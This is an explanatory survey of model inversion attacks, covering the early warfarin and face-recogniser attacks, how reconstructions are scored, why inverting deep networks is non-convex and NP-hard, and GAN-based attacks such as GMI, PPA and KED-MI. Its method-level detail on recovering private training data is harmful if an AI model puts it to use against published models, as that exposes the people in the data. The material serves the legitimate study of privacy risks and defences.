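# Why deep models are hard to invert, and whether more powerful models leak more private data

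## What is model inversion, and what can it recover?

A model inversion attack uses a trained machine-learning model to reconstruct what its private training data looked like. The attacker can't see the data, but has public information and either the model itself or a way to query it. Hospitals and companies often publish models trained on confidential data, or sell access to them, so it matters how much of that data an attacker can recover. *Privacy Leakage on DNNs* (Fang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) covers more than 130 papers on these attacks and the defences against them, starting with the first attack in 2014.

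Most of this work concerns classifiers. A classifier takes an input x, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and estimates the probability p(y|x) that x belongs to each class y it can recognise. These probabilities sum to 1. A face recogniser trained on forty people has forty classes, one per person, and predicts the person with the highest probability.

Those probabilities depend on the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Training uses a loss, a score for how badly the model does on an example. The usual loss is −log p(y|x), where y is the correct label. It is 0 if the model gives the correct label a probability of 1, about 0.7 if the probability is 0.5, and about 4.6 if it is 0.01. Gradient descent computes how the loss would change with each weight, moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats.

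An attacker can run the same procedure with the roles exchanged. They hold the weights fixed, choose a class y to attack, and adjust the input. Each step is

x ← x − λ ∇ₓ[−log p(y|x)],

where ∇ₓ is the slope of the loss with respect to every pixel and λ is a small step size. The quantity in brackets is the identity loss. As it falls, the model grows more confident that x shows the chosen person.

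A model can be confident about an unrealistic picture, though. The attacker wants an input x that is probable given the class y, and Bayes' rule gives that probability as p(x|y) = p(y|x)p(x)/p(y). Since p(y) is the same for every candidate, inversion becomes a search for the x that maximises p(y|x)p(x). The target model, meaning the model under attack, supplies p(y|x), which is the only source of private information in the search. The prior, p(x), represents what the attacker knows about inputs in general, such as how faces are put together or how common a gene variant is. The prior alone would produce a plausible face belonging to nobody in particular. The attacker still needs it, because maximising p(y|x) alone might produce static. If a patch of static scores 0.99 for the attacked name and a realistic face scores 0.90, the face can rank higher only when the prior is included.

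Computing the gradient directly requires white-box access, meaning the attacker has the model's weights. With black-box access, the attacker can only submit inputs and read the outputs, so they must either estimate the gradient from many queries or use a method that doesn't need it.

### The first two attacks

*Privacy in Pharmacogenetics* (Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues, 2014) describes an inversion attack on a model that sets the dose of warfarin, a blood thinner. The right dose can differ tenfold between patients and depends partly on two genes, VKORC1 and CYP2C9. The model was a linear regression, a weighted sum of facts about the patient, fitted to data from 2,644 people. Its output y was a dose rather than a class, but the logic of inversion is the same.

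The attacker in this study had black-box access to the model and wanted a patient's genotype. They knew the patient's stable dose and some background (in one version, age, race, height and weight; in another, everything except the genes). They also knew how common each attribute value was in the data and how large the model's errors tended to be. The gene VKORC1 has three possible genotypes, so the attacker could complete the patient's record with each one, run the model, and compare the predicted dose with the real dose. Each candidate's score was p(y|x)p(x), the probability of an error of that size multiplied by the frequencies of the attribute values, summed over the possible values of any other unknown attributes.

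The attack guessed patients' VKORC1 variant correctly up to 58% of the time, compared with 36% for always guessing the most common variant. A model trained specifically to predict this variant did only about 5 percentage points better than the attack. For CYP2C9, neither the attack nor a model trained for the task was more accurate than the 75% baseline.

Most of the gain on VKORC1 did not depend on the patient having been in the training set. Accuracy was only 3 points lower on held-out patients. The regression had captured a relation between gene and dose that also holds for people outside the training set, so it is debatable how far this counts as a leak of training data. Patients whose genotype is guessed are equally exposed whether or not it counts as a leak, but withdrawing their records would have done little to protect them.

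The same team tried differential privacy, a guarantee that adding or removing one record changes the distribution of trained models only slightly. Smaller values of a parameter, ε, make the guarantee stricter. At ε = 1, the attack on VKORC1 beat the baseline by only about 5 points. But in simulated clinical trials, using models with ε of 5 or less to set doses raised the risk of death and other bad outcomes to as much as 1.26 times the risk under ordinary fixed dosing.

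Trying every possibility is feasible for three gene variants but not for photographs. *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures* (Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart, 2015) therefore uses gradient descent on the pixels to try to recover images of 10,304 pixels, each with a continuous brightness. The attack targets three face recognisers trained on seven photographs of each of 40 people, with three more per person held back. The simplest, softmax regression, computes one weighted sum of the pixels per person and turns the sums into probabilities. The multilayer perceptron adds a hidden layer of 3,000 units, and the stacked denoising autoencoder has two hidden layers, of 1,000 and 300 units.

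The attack started from an all-zero image and ran for up to 5,000 steps to minimise 1 − p(y|x), which is lowest where the identity loss is lowest. It used no prior except some denoising and sharpening for the autoencoder.

| Target model | Classification error | Average attack time | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression | 7.5% | 1.4 seconds | Sharp, recognisable features |
| Multilayer perceptron | 4.2% | about 21 minutes | Faint outline of the features |
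| Stacked denoising autoencoder | 3.3% | about 12 minutes | Considerably blurrier |

The researchers tested each reconstruction by showing it to paid online workers, who had to pick the matching person from five photographs or say that the person wasn't there. Random guessing would succeed just under 20% of the time. For softmax regression, the workers answered correctly in 75% of trials, and when the person was among the photographs, they chose the right one up to 87% of the time. The paper also reports close to 95% for "skilled" workers, but the researchers selected those workers partly for their accuracy on this task, so 75% is the fairer figure. Results for the other two models were worse, but still at least twice as good as chance.

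With black-box access to softmax regression, the attack also worked and took about a minute. For the two larger models, estimating gradients by repeated queries would have taken 50 to 80 days per face. Rounding the reported probabilities to the nearest 0.05 spoiled the black-box reconstruction.

The clearest faces in the table come from the least accurate classifier. The more accurate networks may have held less visual information about their subjects, or they may have held as much and gradient descent failed to recover it. The same method recovered almost nothing from the deep networks that came later.

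### A likeness, an attribute or a record

The faces reconstructed in 2015 are likenesses typical of a class. The workers matched them against photographs that the researchers had kept out of training, so a correct match showed that the image resembled the person, not that it copied any picture. Later attacks on image classifiers have the same aim. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (Torp, Smith and Breuer, 2026) describes current methods as trying to infer the characteristics of each class as a whole, whereas early ones tried to recover individual training examples.

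How much harm a likeness does depends on what the classes are. *The Secret Revealer* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2019) attacked a disease classifier trained on chest X-rays and several face recognisers. A typical image for a diagnosis shows roughly what the disease looks like on an X-ray, which textbooks also show. In a face recogniser, each class is one person, so a typical image of the class identifies that person even if it doesn't exactly match any training photograph.

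An attribute is a single fact about a particular person, such as the warfarin patient's genotype. To recover it, the attacker starts with most of the person's record and infers the missing fact. *Are Your Sensitive Attributes Private?* (2022) studies this attack on classifiers when the attacker knows a person's non-sensitive attributes and has only black-box access. In the 2015 paper, Fredrikson and colleagues also attacked decision trees, models that sort people by a sequence of questions. One tree came from a survey on how Americans like their steak, which had also asked whether respondents had ever cheated on a partner. The published tree listed how many respondents had followed each path. Using those counts, the attack identified 21% of the respondents who had answered yes, with no false positives. Its precision was much lower for people outside the training data, so this tree, unlike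 the warfarin regression, exposed its own respondents far more than strangers.

Recovering an exact training record, such as a particular photograph or passage of text, is a stronger result than either. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) lists training data extraction as a separate attack from model inversion, but Fang and colleagues describe inversion as fully reconstructing training samples. For image classifiers, the evidence usually supports a weaker claim than full reconstruction.

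Membership inference is a different attack, in which the attacker already has a complete record and tries to determine whether it was in the training set. Nothing has to be reconstructed, but the attack can still do harm, since learning that someone's record was used to train a model of cancer patients reveals a diagnosis. A model may show what a class looks like without showing which examples it was trained on, so a result about one attack does not carry over to the other.

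### Scoring a reconstruction

Line-ups with human judges are slow, so most researchers now use attack accuracy, which is the share of reconstructions that a separate evaluation classifier assigns to the attacked class. Zhang and colleagues introduced the measure in this form. Their evaluator had to differ from the target model because a reconstruction can contain patterns that one particular network responds to but that mean nothing to a person. It also had to be good at the task, and it recognised 96% of the relevant identities correctly.

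Scoring reconstructions with a different network is a weak safeguard. Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation*, re-scored 27 attack set-ups by showing each reconstruction to Gemini 2.0, a general-purpose model that handles images, beside four real photographs of the target. In one set-up, attack accuracy was 91% under the standard evaluator but 28% under Gemini. The re-scored accuracy was below 80% in all 27 set-ups. Gemini also makes mistakes, but it was right about 95% of the time on pairs of real photographs.

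The standard evaluator can also score reconstructions too low. In *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026) scored one set of reconstructions with two evaluators. The usual one recognised 43% of them, while one they had trained to withstand small adversarial changes to its input recognised 90%. They also showed that modest changes to an attack's loss and step size could raise its accuracy against one defended model from 10.5% to 69.2%. A low score may therefore mean that the model is private, that the attack searched badly, or that the evaluator failed to recognise successful reconstructions. Comparisons between models are more reliable when the attack and the evaluator stay the same, though the attack may still suit one model better than another.

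### What makes a model "powerful"

Zhang and colleagues argue that a model's predictive power and its vulnerability to inversion are "two sides of the same coin". Whether more powerful models therefore leak more depends on what "powerful" means, and the word has at least three meanings here.

Capacity is how complex a function the model can fit, and parameter count is the usual rough measure. Accuracy is the share of unseen test inputs that the model classifies correctly. A large network can be inaccurate. Torp and colleagues trained the same 152-layer network on face photographs twice, once with the right names and once with the names shuffled. Both versions fitted their training data almost perfectly. On new photographs, the version trained with the right names was correct 95.8% of the time, and the version trained with shuffled names was correct 0.1% of the time.

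Predictive power, in the sense that Zhang and colleagues use, measures how much the sensitive part of an input helps the model. Split the input into a sensitive part x_s, such as the face, and a non-sensitive part x_ns, such as the background. Predictive power is the average over the data of

log p(y|x_s, x_ns) − log p(y|x_ns).

If a model gives the correct name a probability of 0.2 with the face masked and 0.8 with it visible, the gain from the face is log 4, or about 1.4. A second model that relies on hair and background might go from 0.7 to 0.9. It recognises the person better, but its gain from the face is only about 0.25.

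These meanings lead to different advice. If capacity drives leakage, an organisation with private data should train a smaller network. If accuracy drives it, the organisation has to accept more mistakes, whatever the size of the network. If the cause is predictive power drawn from sensitive features, the organisation might keep both size and accuracy by getting the model to rely on other features.

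The 2015 face experiment cannot distinguish between these possibilities because its three models differed in several ways at once. Even their order by capacity is unclear. Fredrikson and colleagues call the autoencoder the most complex of the three, but the layer sizes they give imply that it has about 11 million weights, compared with about 31 million for the perceptron and 0.4 million for softmax regression.

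## Why is inverting a deep network a non-convex problem?

Zhang and colleagues attribute much of the early attacks' failure on neural networks to non-convexity. Even one hidden layer makes the attacker's search problem non-convex, they argue, so gradient descent easily gets stuck. They also describe the problem as ill-posed, meaning that many different inputs produce the same output.

A function f is convex if its graph never rises above the chord, the straight line joining two of its points. In symbols, for any inputs a and b and any t between 0 and 1,

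f(ta + (1 − t)b) ≤ t f(a) + (1 − t) f(b).

A bowl is convex, unlike a landscape with two separate valleys. This matters because gradient descent uses only the slope at the current point, so it can stop at a local minimum, a point with nothing lower nearby. On a convex function, every local minimum is also a lowest point overall. If some distant point were lower, the chord from the local minimum to it would slope downwards. The function never rises above the chord, so it would also be lower right beside the local minimum, which contradicts the definition.

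For smooth functions there is an equivalent test: the curvature, or second derivative, along every straight line must never be negative.

### Softmax regression is convex

In softmax regression, the weighted sum for class j, called its score or logit, is w_j·x + b_j, where w_j holds one weight per pixel and b_j is a constant. The probability p_j is exp(w_j·x + b_j) divided by the sum of the same expression over all classes, so the identity loss for the attacked class y is

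L(x) = −(w_y·x + b_y) + log Σ_j exp(w_j·x + b_j).

Suppose the attacker changes the image steadily in some direction v, for example by brightening the pixels around the eyes. Logit j then changes at a constant rate, a_j = w_j·v. The first term of the loss is a straight line and has no curvature. Differentiating the second term twice gives

Σ_j p_j a_j² − (Σ_j p_j a_j)².

This is the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean, which is the variance of a quantity that takes the value a_j with probability p_j. With probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rates of 2, 0 and −1, the variance is 2.2 − 0.64 = 1.56. A variance can't be negative, whatever the image x and direction v, so the identity loss is convex in x.

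A convex loss may have no minimum, because it can keep falling towards 0 as the pixel values grow without limit. Real pixels range only from black to white, and the loss does have a minimum within that range. Adding a prior preserves convexity if −log p(x) is also convex, as it is for a bell-shaped Gaussian prior, but a realistic prior over faces doesn't have such a simple form.

The 2015 attack minimised 1 − p(y|x) instead of the identity loss. That function isn't convex even for softmax regression, but its gradient is the identity loss's gradient multiplied by p(y|x), which is never 0, so it adds no places for descent to get stuck. This is consistent with the attack working better on softmax regression than on the two networks with hidden layers, but the models also differed in other ways, so it's impossible to say how much of the gap came from convexity.

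### What a hidden layer changes

Once there is a hidden layer, the logits no longer change at constant rates as the image changes. Each logit z_j(x) has a curvature of its own, and the curvature of the loss becomes

∇²L = JᵀHJ + Σ_j (p_j − 1[j = y]) ∇²z_j.

Here ∇² is the table of second derivatives with respect to the pixels, and 1[j = y] is 1 for the attacked class and 0 for the others. J holds the slope of every logit with respect to every pixel. H is the curvature of the loss with respect to the logits, with entries p_j(1 − p_j) on its diagonal and −p_i p_j elsewhere.

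The first term, JᵀHJ, is the same variance as before, computed from the logits' current slopes, so it is never negative. *On Task Vectors and Gradients* (2025) identifies H as the covariance matrix of a categorical variable, and *Why Adversarial Training of ReLU Networks Is Difficult?* (2022) proves that H has no negative eigenvalues.

The second term can be negative. It multiplies each logit's curvature by the slope of the loss with respect to that logit, which is p_y − 1 for the attacked class and p_j for any other class. The attacked class therefore contributes negative curvature wherever its logit curves upwards, and any other class does so wherever its logit curves downwards. If these contributions outweigh the first term anywhere, the loss is non-convex.

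This happens, for example, with two classes and a single input number. Let s(x) be the logit of the attacked class minus that of the other class. The identity loss is then log(1 + exp(−s)), and its curvature is p(1 − p)(s′)² − (1 − p)s″, where p is the probability of the attacked class. Suppose s(x) = x². At x = 0, p is 0.5, s′ is 0 and s″ is 2, so the curvature is −1. The loss has a local maximum there, and descent moves away from it in opposite directions depending on which side it starts.

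Many image classifiers use ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The graph of a ReLU unit is two straight pieces joined at a kink. A network of these units divides the space of images into linear regions. Within each region, the same units are on and every logit is a linear function of the pixels, so the second term of the formula is zero. *Hessian-based Analysis of Large Batch Training and Robustness to Adversaries* (Yao, Gholami and colleagues, 2018) proved that the curvature of a ReLU network's loss with respect to its input is non-negative almost everywhere. *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation* (Singla, Wallace and colleagues, 2019) derived the exact formula for this curvature, which is JᵀHJ in different notation.

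These results do not prove convexity, because they hold only "almost everywhere". That leaves out the boundaries between regions, where a unit switches on or off and the slope of the loss jumps. Along any line, the slope of a convex function may jump up but never down. A single ReLU unit is enough to break this rule. If s(x) = max(0, x), the loss stays at 0.693 for all negative x and then starts to fall, so its slope jumps down from 0 to −0.5 at x = 0.

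Some networks with a hidden layer have a convex loss. In a two-class network with one hidden layer, if every ReLU unit lowers the score of the attacked class, all the jumps in slope are upward and the loss is convex. But ordinary training does nothing to produce such weights, so Zhang and colleagues' claim is still a safe description of trained networks.

### Three descents on one curve

Six ReLU units are enough to reproduce the attacker's difficulty. Write r(u) for max(0, u), and let the score be

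s(x) = r(x) − 2r(x − 1) + r(x − 2) + 3r(x − 4) − 6r(x − 5) + 3r(x − 6).

The first three units form a triangular peak of height 1 at x = 1, which falls to zero at x = 0 and x = 2. The other three form a peak of height 3 at x = 5, which falls to zero at x = 4 and x = 6. Everywhere else the score is 0.

The loss, log(1 + exp(−s)), is 0.313 at x = 1, 0.693 at x = 3 and 0.049 at x = 5. At x = 3, the chord from x = 1 to x = 5 has a height of 0.181, the average of the loss at its two ends. The loss is far above the chord there, so the function is non-convex. It is still convex between any two neighbouring kinks. Its slope jumps upwards at the two peaks of the score and downwards at the four points where the peaks meet the flat parts.

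Gradient descent with small steps has three different outcomes, depending on where it starts:

| Start | Slope of the loss at the start | Where descent ends | Final loss | Probability of the attacked class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0.5 | −0.378 | x = 1, a poor minimum | 0.313 | 0.73 |
| x = 3 | 0 | x = 3, a plateau | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| x = 4.5 | −0.547 | x = 5, the best minimum | 0.049 | 0.95 |

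From 0.5, descent follows the slope to the nearer, lower peak in the score. To reach x = 5 from there, it would first have to pass through lower scores, which it never does. From 3, it doesn't move at all, because a small change to the input has no effect on the output. Only the start at 4.5 leads to x = 5, the input that the network most strongly associates with the class. The network and its information about the class are the same in all three runs, so a poor result from one run is weak evidence that a model holds little information to recover.

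### Training is a different non-convex problem

Training a deep network is also a non-convex problem, but it varies the weights instead of the input. Ma, Ayaz and Karaman (2018) make the same distinction in *Invertibility of Convolutional Generative Networks from Partial Measurements*, noting that inversion happens after training and is independent of it.

Training is non-convex partly because of a symmetry that inversion lacks. Two hidden units can exchange all their weights without changing the network's output, so a good set of weights has many equally good rearrangements. Halfway between two such rearrangements, the exchanged units become identical, and the network generally performs worse. In inversion, the attacker searches over pixels instead of weights, and exchanging two pixels generally changes the face.

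Yao and colleagues measured the curvature of the loss with respect to both the weights and the inputs of a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes. When they raised the number of examples in each training step from 16 to 2,048, the largest curvature in the weights rose from 0.64 to 80.18. The largest curvature in the inputs rose only from 2.69 to 5.18, with a dip to 1.41 in between. An attacker who knew how sharply the loss curved in the weights could therefore have inferred little about how sharply it curved in the pixels.

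The two problems also differ in computational difficulty. *The Computational Complexity of Training ReLU(s)* (2018) proves that finding the weights that best fit even a single ReLU unit to a set of data is NP-hard, so no fast general algorithm is known. The input that most activates a single ReLU unit is easy to find, because each pixel should be white if its weight is positive and black if its weight is negative.

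### Non-convex does not mean impossible

The simplest remedy is to restart from a different point. In the six-unit example, a start chosen at random between 0 and 6 has a one-in-three chance of leading to the best minimum. With five independent starts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (2/3)⁵, or about 87%. In their attack on deep face recognisers, Zhang and colleagues ran 1,500 steps from each of five random starting points and kept the result with the lowest identity loss.

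Restarts look less promising when there are many inputs. Suppose that each of ten inputs has its own copy of the six units, and the network adds up the ten scores. To reach the best minimum, all ten inputs must start near their higher peak, which happens once in 59,049 random starts. But an attacker may not need the best minimum. If descent runs to its end, a typical start reaches a total score of about 13 out of a possible 30, which already gives the attacked class a probability above 0.99999, so the loss can be low even when almost all starts end in poor local minima.

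A different algorithm may also solve a non-convex problem where gradient descent fails. Lei, Jalal and colleagues (2019), in *Inverting Deep Generative models, One layer at a time*, studied generators, networks that turn a short list of numbers into an image. Using a small generator trained on handwritten digits, they tried to recover the list from the image. Gradient descent missed the best solution in almost every case. Their own method works backwards through the layers and solves a linear program for each one. A linear program optimises a linear quantity under linear constraints, which computers do quickly. This method recovered the original list with good accuracy most of the time. An attacker on a classifier has a harder task, because they don't have the image to work back from.

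An attacker can always find the best minimum for a ReLU network by solving the problem separately in each linear region, where the loss is convex, and keeping the best answer. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo et al., 2025) analyses this approach for finding a network's highest score. If the network has d inputs and k hidden layers of at most n units each, the number of regions grows no faster than n^(kd), and each region requires solving one linear program.

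The six-unit example has only seven regions, so the method solves it quickly. But a ReLU network the size of the 2015 perceptron, with 3,000 hidden units and 10,304 input pixels, could have as many as 2^3000 regions, a 904-digit number. An attacker who wants a guaranteed answer for a network that large needs a way to avoid checking every region.

### Is there a shortcut that always works?

There is probably no fast way to solve an NP-hard problem. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. A method is fast if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Nobody has found such a method for any NP-hard problem, and most researchers doubt that one exists.

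Lei and colleagues proved two results of this kind about generators by rewriting 3SAT, a known NP-hard problem, as a problem about networks. 3SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for each variable satisfies every clause in a list, where a clause looks like "A or B or not C".

Their first theorem concerns a ReLU network with two layers, one output, and inputs that are each +1 (true) or −1 (false). Each clause becomes one hidden unit. For the clause above, the unit computes max(0, −a − b + c − 2), which is 1 if all three parts of the clause fail and 0 otherwise. The output is the sum of these units, so it is 0 exactly when the inputs satisfy every clause. A fast method for deciding, for every such network, whether some input gives an output of 0 would therefore also solve 3SAT quickly.

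The second theorem allows any real numbers as inputs, but needs four layers and two outputs. The first two layers clip each input to the range from −1 to 1. One output sums the absolute values of the clipped inputs, and requiring this sum to equal the number of inputs forces each clipped input to be exactly +1 or −1. The rest of the network works as before. The theorem extends to deeper networks, but not to a single layer, where a linear program finds an exact match whenever one exists.

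Both theorems are about reproducing a given output exactly. An attacker on a classifier wants the highest score for a class, and a result by Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, is closer to that. They proved NP-hardness for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, one output, and n inputs that each lie between 0 and 1, as pixel values do. Their network computes

Σ_i |x_i − ½| − Σ_clauses max(0, 1 − t),

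where t counts the true parts of a clause when every input is 0 or 1. The first sum can't exceed n/2, and it reaches n/2 only if every input is exactly 0 or 1. The second sum takes away a point for each clause that fails. The output can therefore reach n/2 only if some assignment satisfies the whole formula.

Sälzer and Lange's result is about verifying that networks are safe, but it applies directly to inversion. If the output is the score s of a two-class model, the identity loss can fall to log(1 + exp(−n/2)) in exactly the same cases. Finding the lowest identity loss over ordinary pixel values is therefore NP-hard in general, even with one hidden layer. Accepting an approximate answer doesn't always help, because Froese and colleagues proved that approximating a ReLU network's maximum within any constant factor is also NP-hard.

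These theorems don't bound how long the search must take. *On the Fine-Grained Hardness of Inverting Generative Models* (Duman Keles and Hegde, 2023) derived lower bounds of roughly 2ⁿ steps for inverting a generator with n inputs. The bounds for exact inversion, and for some kinds of approximate inversion, assume the strong exponential time hypothesis. This hypothesis holds that no algorithm for satisfiability problems like 3SAT does substantially better than trying every assignment once the clauses are long enough. The bound for approximate inversion measured by Euclidean distance assumes only the weaker exponential time hypothesis.

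In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof that both hypotheses are false. Results that depend on them may still be true but have lost their support, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow points out in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). This includes Froese and colleagues' claim that going through the regions one by one is essentially the best possible method. The NP-hardness results still hold because they don't depend on either hypothesis.

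Attackers gain nothing practical from the refutation. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the version of the new algorithm with the best bound tries every assignment unless the formula has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store.

### Why worst-case hardness does not protect a trained model

A hospital that publishes a classifier can't rely on any of these theorems for privacy. Unless P = NP, NP-hardness rules out a fast method that inverts every possible network, but a fast method could still exist for every network anyone has ever trained. The proofs use networks whose weights are chosen to encode logic puzzles, whereas a face recogniser learns its weights from photographs.

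Some families of networks are provably easy to invert, including the generators with random weights and sufficiently widening layers studied by Lei and colleagues and by Ma and colleagues. No theorem shows whether trained classifiers are easy or hard to invert. Cryptography requires a stronger form of hardness, because a cipher is useful only if almost every randomly chosen key is hard to break. Nobody has proved a comparable result for inverting trained classifiers.

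The theorems also concern a task that demands more precision than an attacker needs. In Sälzer and Lange's network with 100 inputs, an assignment that satisfies every clause scores 50, and one that breaks a single clause scores 49. Telling whether a score of 50 is attainable may be extremely hard, but the identity losses at the two scores differ by less than 10⁻²¹, which no attacker would care about. Froese and colleagues' result on approximation shows that for some networks even a roughly correct maximum is infeasible to compute, but they too built those networks for the proof.

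The image with the lowest loss is also not necessarily the most revealing one, since static can have a lower loss than a face. Zhang and colleagues' attack produced recognisable faces from deep networks by changing the set of images that ordinary gradient descent could reach, though the problem was still non-convex.

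## Why do low-loss images often mean nothing, and how does an image generator help?

Zhang and colleagues tested the 2015 attack, which runs gradient descent directly on the pixels, against three deep face recognisers trained on photographs of 1,000 people. The evaluation classifier identified the right person in 0% of the reconstructions, and the right person was among its top five predictions at most 1% of the time. The reconstructions were about as far from the target person's photographs, measured by the classifier's internal features, as realistic faces made with no knowledge of that person.

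Yet the target models assigned these meaningless images to the right person, so local minima can't be the whole explanation. A search that stops in a poor local minimum should produce an image that the target model doesn't assign to the right person. A correct label means only that the right person ranked first out of 1,000, so some runs may still have stopped short of the lowest possible loss. But there is no reason to think that a lower loss would have made the images look like faces.

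### Many images, one output

Non-convexity makes the lowest loss hard to reach. Non-convexity is easy to confuse with ill-posedness, which means that even an image with the lowest loss may not look like the person.

Counting dimensions shows how ill-posed the problem is. Each photograph in this experiment was 64 by 64 pixels in three colours, or 12,288 numbers, and the target models had 1,000 logits, one per person. Within one linear region of a ReLU network, fixing all 1,000 logits places at most 1,000 linear constraints on the image. The image can therefore change in at least 11,288 independent directions without affecting the output, until it reaches the edge of the region. The attacker also doesn't know which logits the person's real photographs produce, only that the model should assign the person's name a high probability, which is a single condition on 12,288 numbers.

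Either difficulty can occur without the other. The six-unit example had one best input, which two of the three descents missed. Softmax regression has a convex loss, but the 2015 version had only 40 logits for 10,304 pixels, so inverting it was badly ill-posed.

The 2015 attack probably got recognisable faces from softmax regression because of how the model trains. For a training photograph x, the slope of the loss with respect to the weights w_j is (p_j − 1[j = y])x, which is a multiple of the photograph. If the weights start at zero, each w_j therefore ends up as a weighted sum of training photographs. The attack changes the image by a weighted sum of the w_j at every step. If it starts from a blank image and no pixel hits its limit, the model's structure acts as a prior by restricting the result to blends of training photographs.

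Deep face recognisers lack this structure. Their first layers compare small patches of the image with small filters, so the gradient with respect to the pixels is a sum of small patterns that may not form a face.

### The link to adversarial examples

Zhang and colleagues compare the failed reconstructions to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model give a wrong answer. These exist partly because images have so many pixels. Suppose the slope of a logit is 0.01 in size for each of the image's 12,288 numbers, positive for some and negative for others. A change of 0.02 is hard to see on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white. If every number changes by 0.02 in whichever direction raises the logit, and the slopes stay roughly constant, the logit rises by 12,288 × 0.01 × 0.02, or about 2.5, which multiplies the odds of the class by about twelve. If the directions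 were random, the effects would mostly cancel, and the logit would typically move by only about 0.02.

Gradient descent on the pixels finds such coordinated changes even when nobody intends it to, because the gradient gives the sign and size of the slope for every pixel. Someone making an adversarial example usually starts from a real photograph and keeps the change small, whereas a model inversion attacker starts from an image that shows nothing, so the result contains only the accumulated changes. The target model gives this image a high score because thousands of small contributions add up, but the image looks like static to a person.

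### Searching only among realistic images

Zhang and colleagues addressed this by searching only among images that look like faces. Their attack, generative model inversion (GMI), has two stages. In the first, the attacker collects public photographs of other people and uses them to train a generator and a discriminator, which together form a generative adversarial network (GAN). The generator turns a latent vector z, a short list of random numbers, into an image G(z). The discriminator gives each image a score D, which is higher the more the image looks like a real photograph. The attacker trains the generator to produce images with high scores and the discriminator to tell those images from real photographs.

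In the second stage, the attacker leaves both networks fixed and looks for the latent vector that minimises

−log p(y|G(z)) − μD(G(z)).

The first term is the identity loss, and the second is a realism loss weighted by μ. Together, the generator and discriminator replace the prior p(x).

If all the generator's images produced the same internal features in the target model, the identity loss would be the same for all of them. Zhang and colleagues therefore also trained the generator so that different latent vectors produce different features in the target model.

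With no other information about the person, GMI reached an attack accuracy of 28% to 46%, depending on the target model. GMI needed both the generator and the identity loss. Descent on the identity loss without a generator scored 0%, and so did a generator that produced realistic faces without using the identity loss. The second result shows that the public photographs alone did not reveal the private faces.

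Cutting the public photographs from 1,000 people to 100 lowered attack accuracy by at most 7 percentage points. The photographs' style mattered more than their number. Accuracy fell by over 20 points when the attackers used a different photo collection, though aligning and cropping those faces recovered much of the loss.

### What the generator leaves unsolved

The generator greatly reduces the number of dimensions to search, since a latent vector usually has at most a few hundred numbers, and it excludes most images that look like static. But the problem is still ill-posed because the identity loss is a single number. In a latent space of 100 dimensions, the vectors that share a given loss generally form a 99-dimensional surface.

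*Knowledge-Enriched Distributional Model Inversion Attacks*, by Chen, Kahla and colleagues, describes an attack on a model that recognises the handwritten digits 0 to 4, using a generator trained only on the digits 5 to 9. When reconstructing a 0, the GMI attack tended to produce a realistic 6. The target model had not been trained to distinguish a 6 from a 0, so it classified the 6 as a 0 and the loss was low even though the digit was wrong.

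*Plug & Play Attacks* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2022) shows the same problem with faces. Three generated faces look unlike each other and unlike the target person, but the target model gives each a probability close to 1 of being that person. The paper points out that a classifier needs to learn only enough features to separate one class from the others. If a beard and a particular hairline are enough to identify someone among 1,000 people, the model may never learn the shape of their nose, and then no search can recover it.

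The problem is also still non-convex, and a generator can even make a convex problem non-convex. For example, a two-class model whose score is x has a convex loss. If a generator computes x = z², the score becomes z², which gave a non-convex loss in the earlier two-class example. Real generators are deep networks, which distort the search space far more.

This is why attackers still restart from several latent vectors. Struppek and colleagues' attack, PPA, also generates many random faces and starts only from those to which the target model already gives the highest probability for the attacked person. After the descent, the attacker randomly crops and resizes each result and keeps the ones that still score highly. The three misleading faces fell from a probability near 1 to nearly 0 under this test, so it can expose a false success without a photograph of the target.

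Struppek and colleagues measured what each part of an attack on one face recogniser contributed by removing it. The full attack reached 94% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 90% without the selection of starting points and to 80% without the final selection, so in this experiment discarding false successes helped more than choosing good starting points. Adding back a realism loss lowered accuracy to 79%. Struppek and colleagues had left it out because it pulls the images towards the public photographs and away from the private ones.

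### When the gradient fades

PPA also changes the loss, because the identity loss flattens as the probability p of the attacked class approaches 1. Its slope with respect to that class's logit is p − 1, which is −0.5 at p = 0.5 but only −0.0001 at p = 0.9999, where the search has almost stopped. An unsuitable starting face that reaches a high probability early therefore keeps most of its original features. This difficulty is separate from non-convexity and ill-posedness, and the convex loss of softmax regression flattens in the same way.

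Struppek and colleagues replaced the identity loss with a distance measure from hyperbolic geometry that stays steep as the output approaches the attacked class. In the same experiment, restoring the usual loss lowered attack accuracy from 94% to 76%, the largest effect of the changes described here.

*Pseudo Label-Guided Model Inversion Attack via Conditional Generative Adversarial Network* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses a simpler alternative, the highest logit of any other class minus the logit of the attacked class. Its slope with respect to the attacked class's logit is always −1. In a two-class model, this loss ranks all images in the same order as the identity loss. It therefore can't make the problem better posed, but it lets the search continue where it would stall under the identity loss.

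### Searching for a distribution instead of one image

When Chen and colleagues began their work, the best attack identified about 45% of faces from a leading recogniser. They concluded that the attacks missed the rest because they were poor, rather than because deep networks retain little about their training data.

KED-MI makes two main changes. First, while the generator is being trained, the discriminator must also predict the probabilities that the target model gives to each public photograph. This encourages the generator to preserve the features that the target model uses. Second, KED-MI searches for the mean and spread of a bell-shaped distribution of latent vectors, minimising the average loss over samples from it. A person's photographs vary in pose, expression and lighting, so a range of images describes the class better than one image does. An isolated low-loss vector also does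 little to lower the average if its neighbours all have a high loss.

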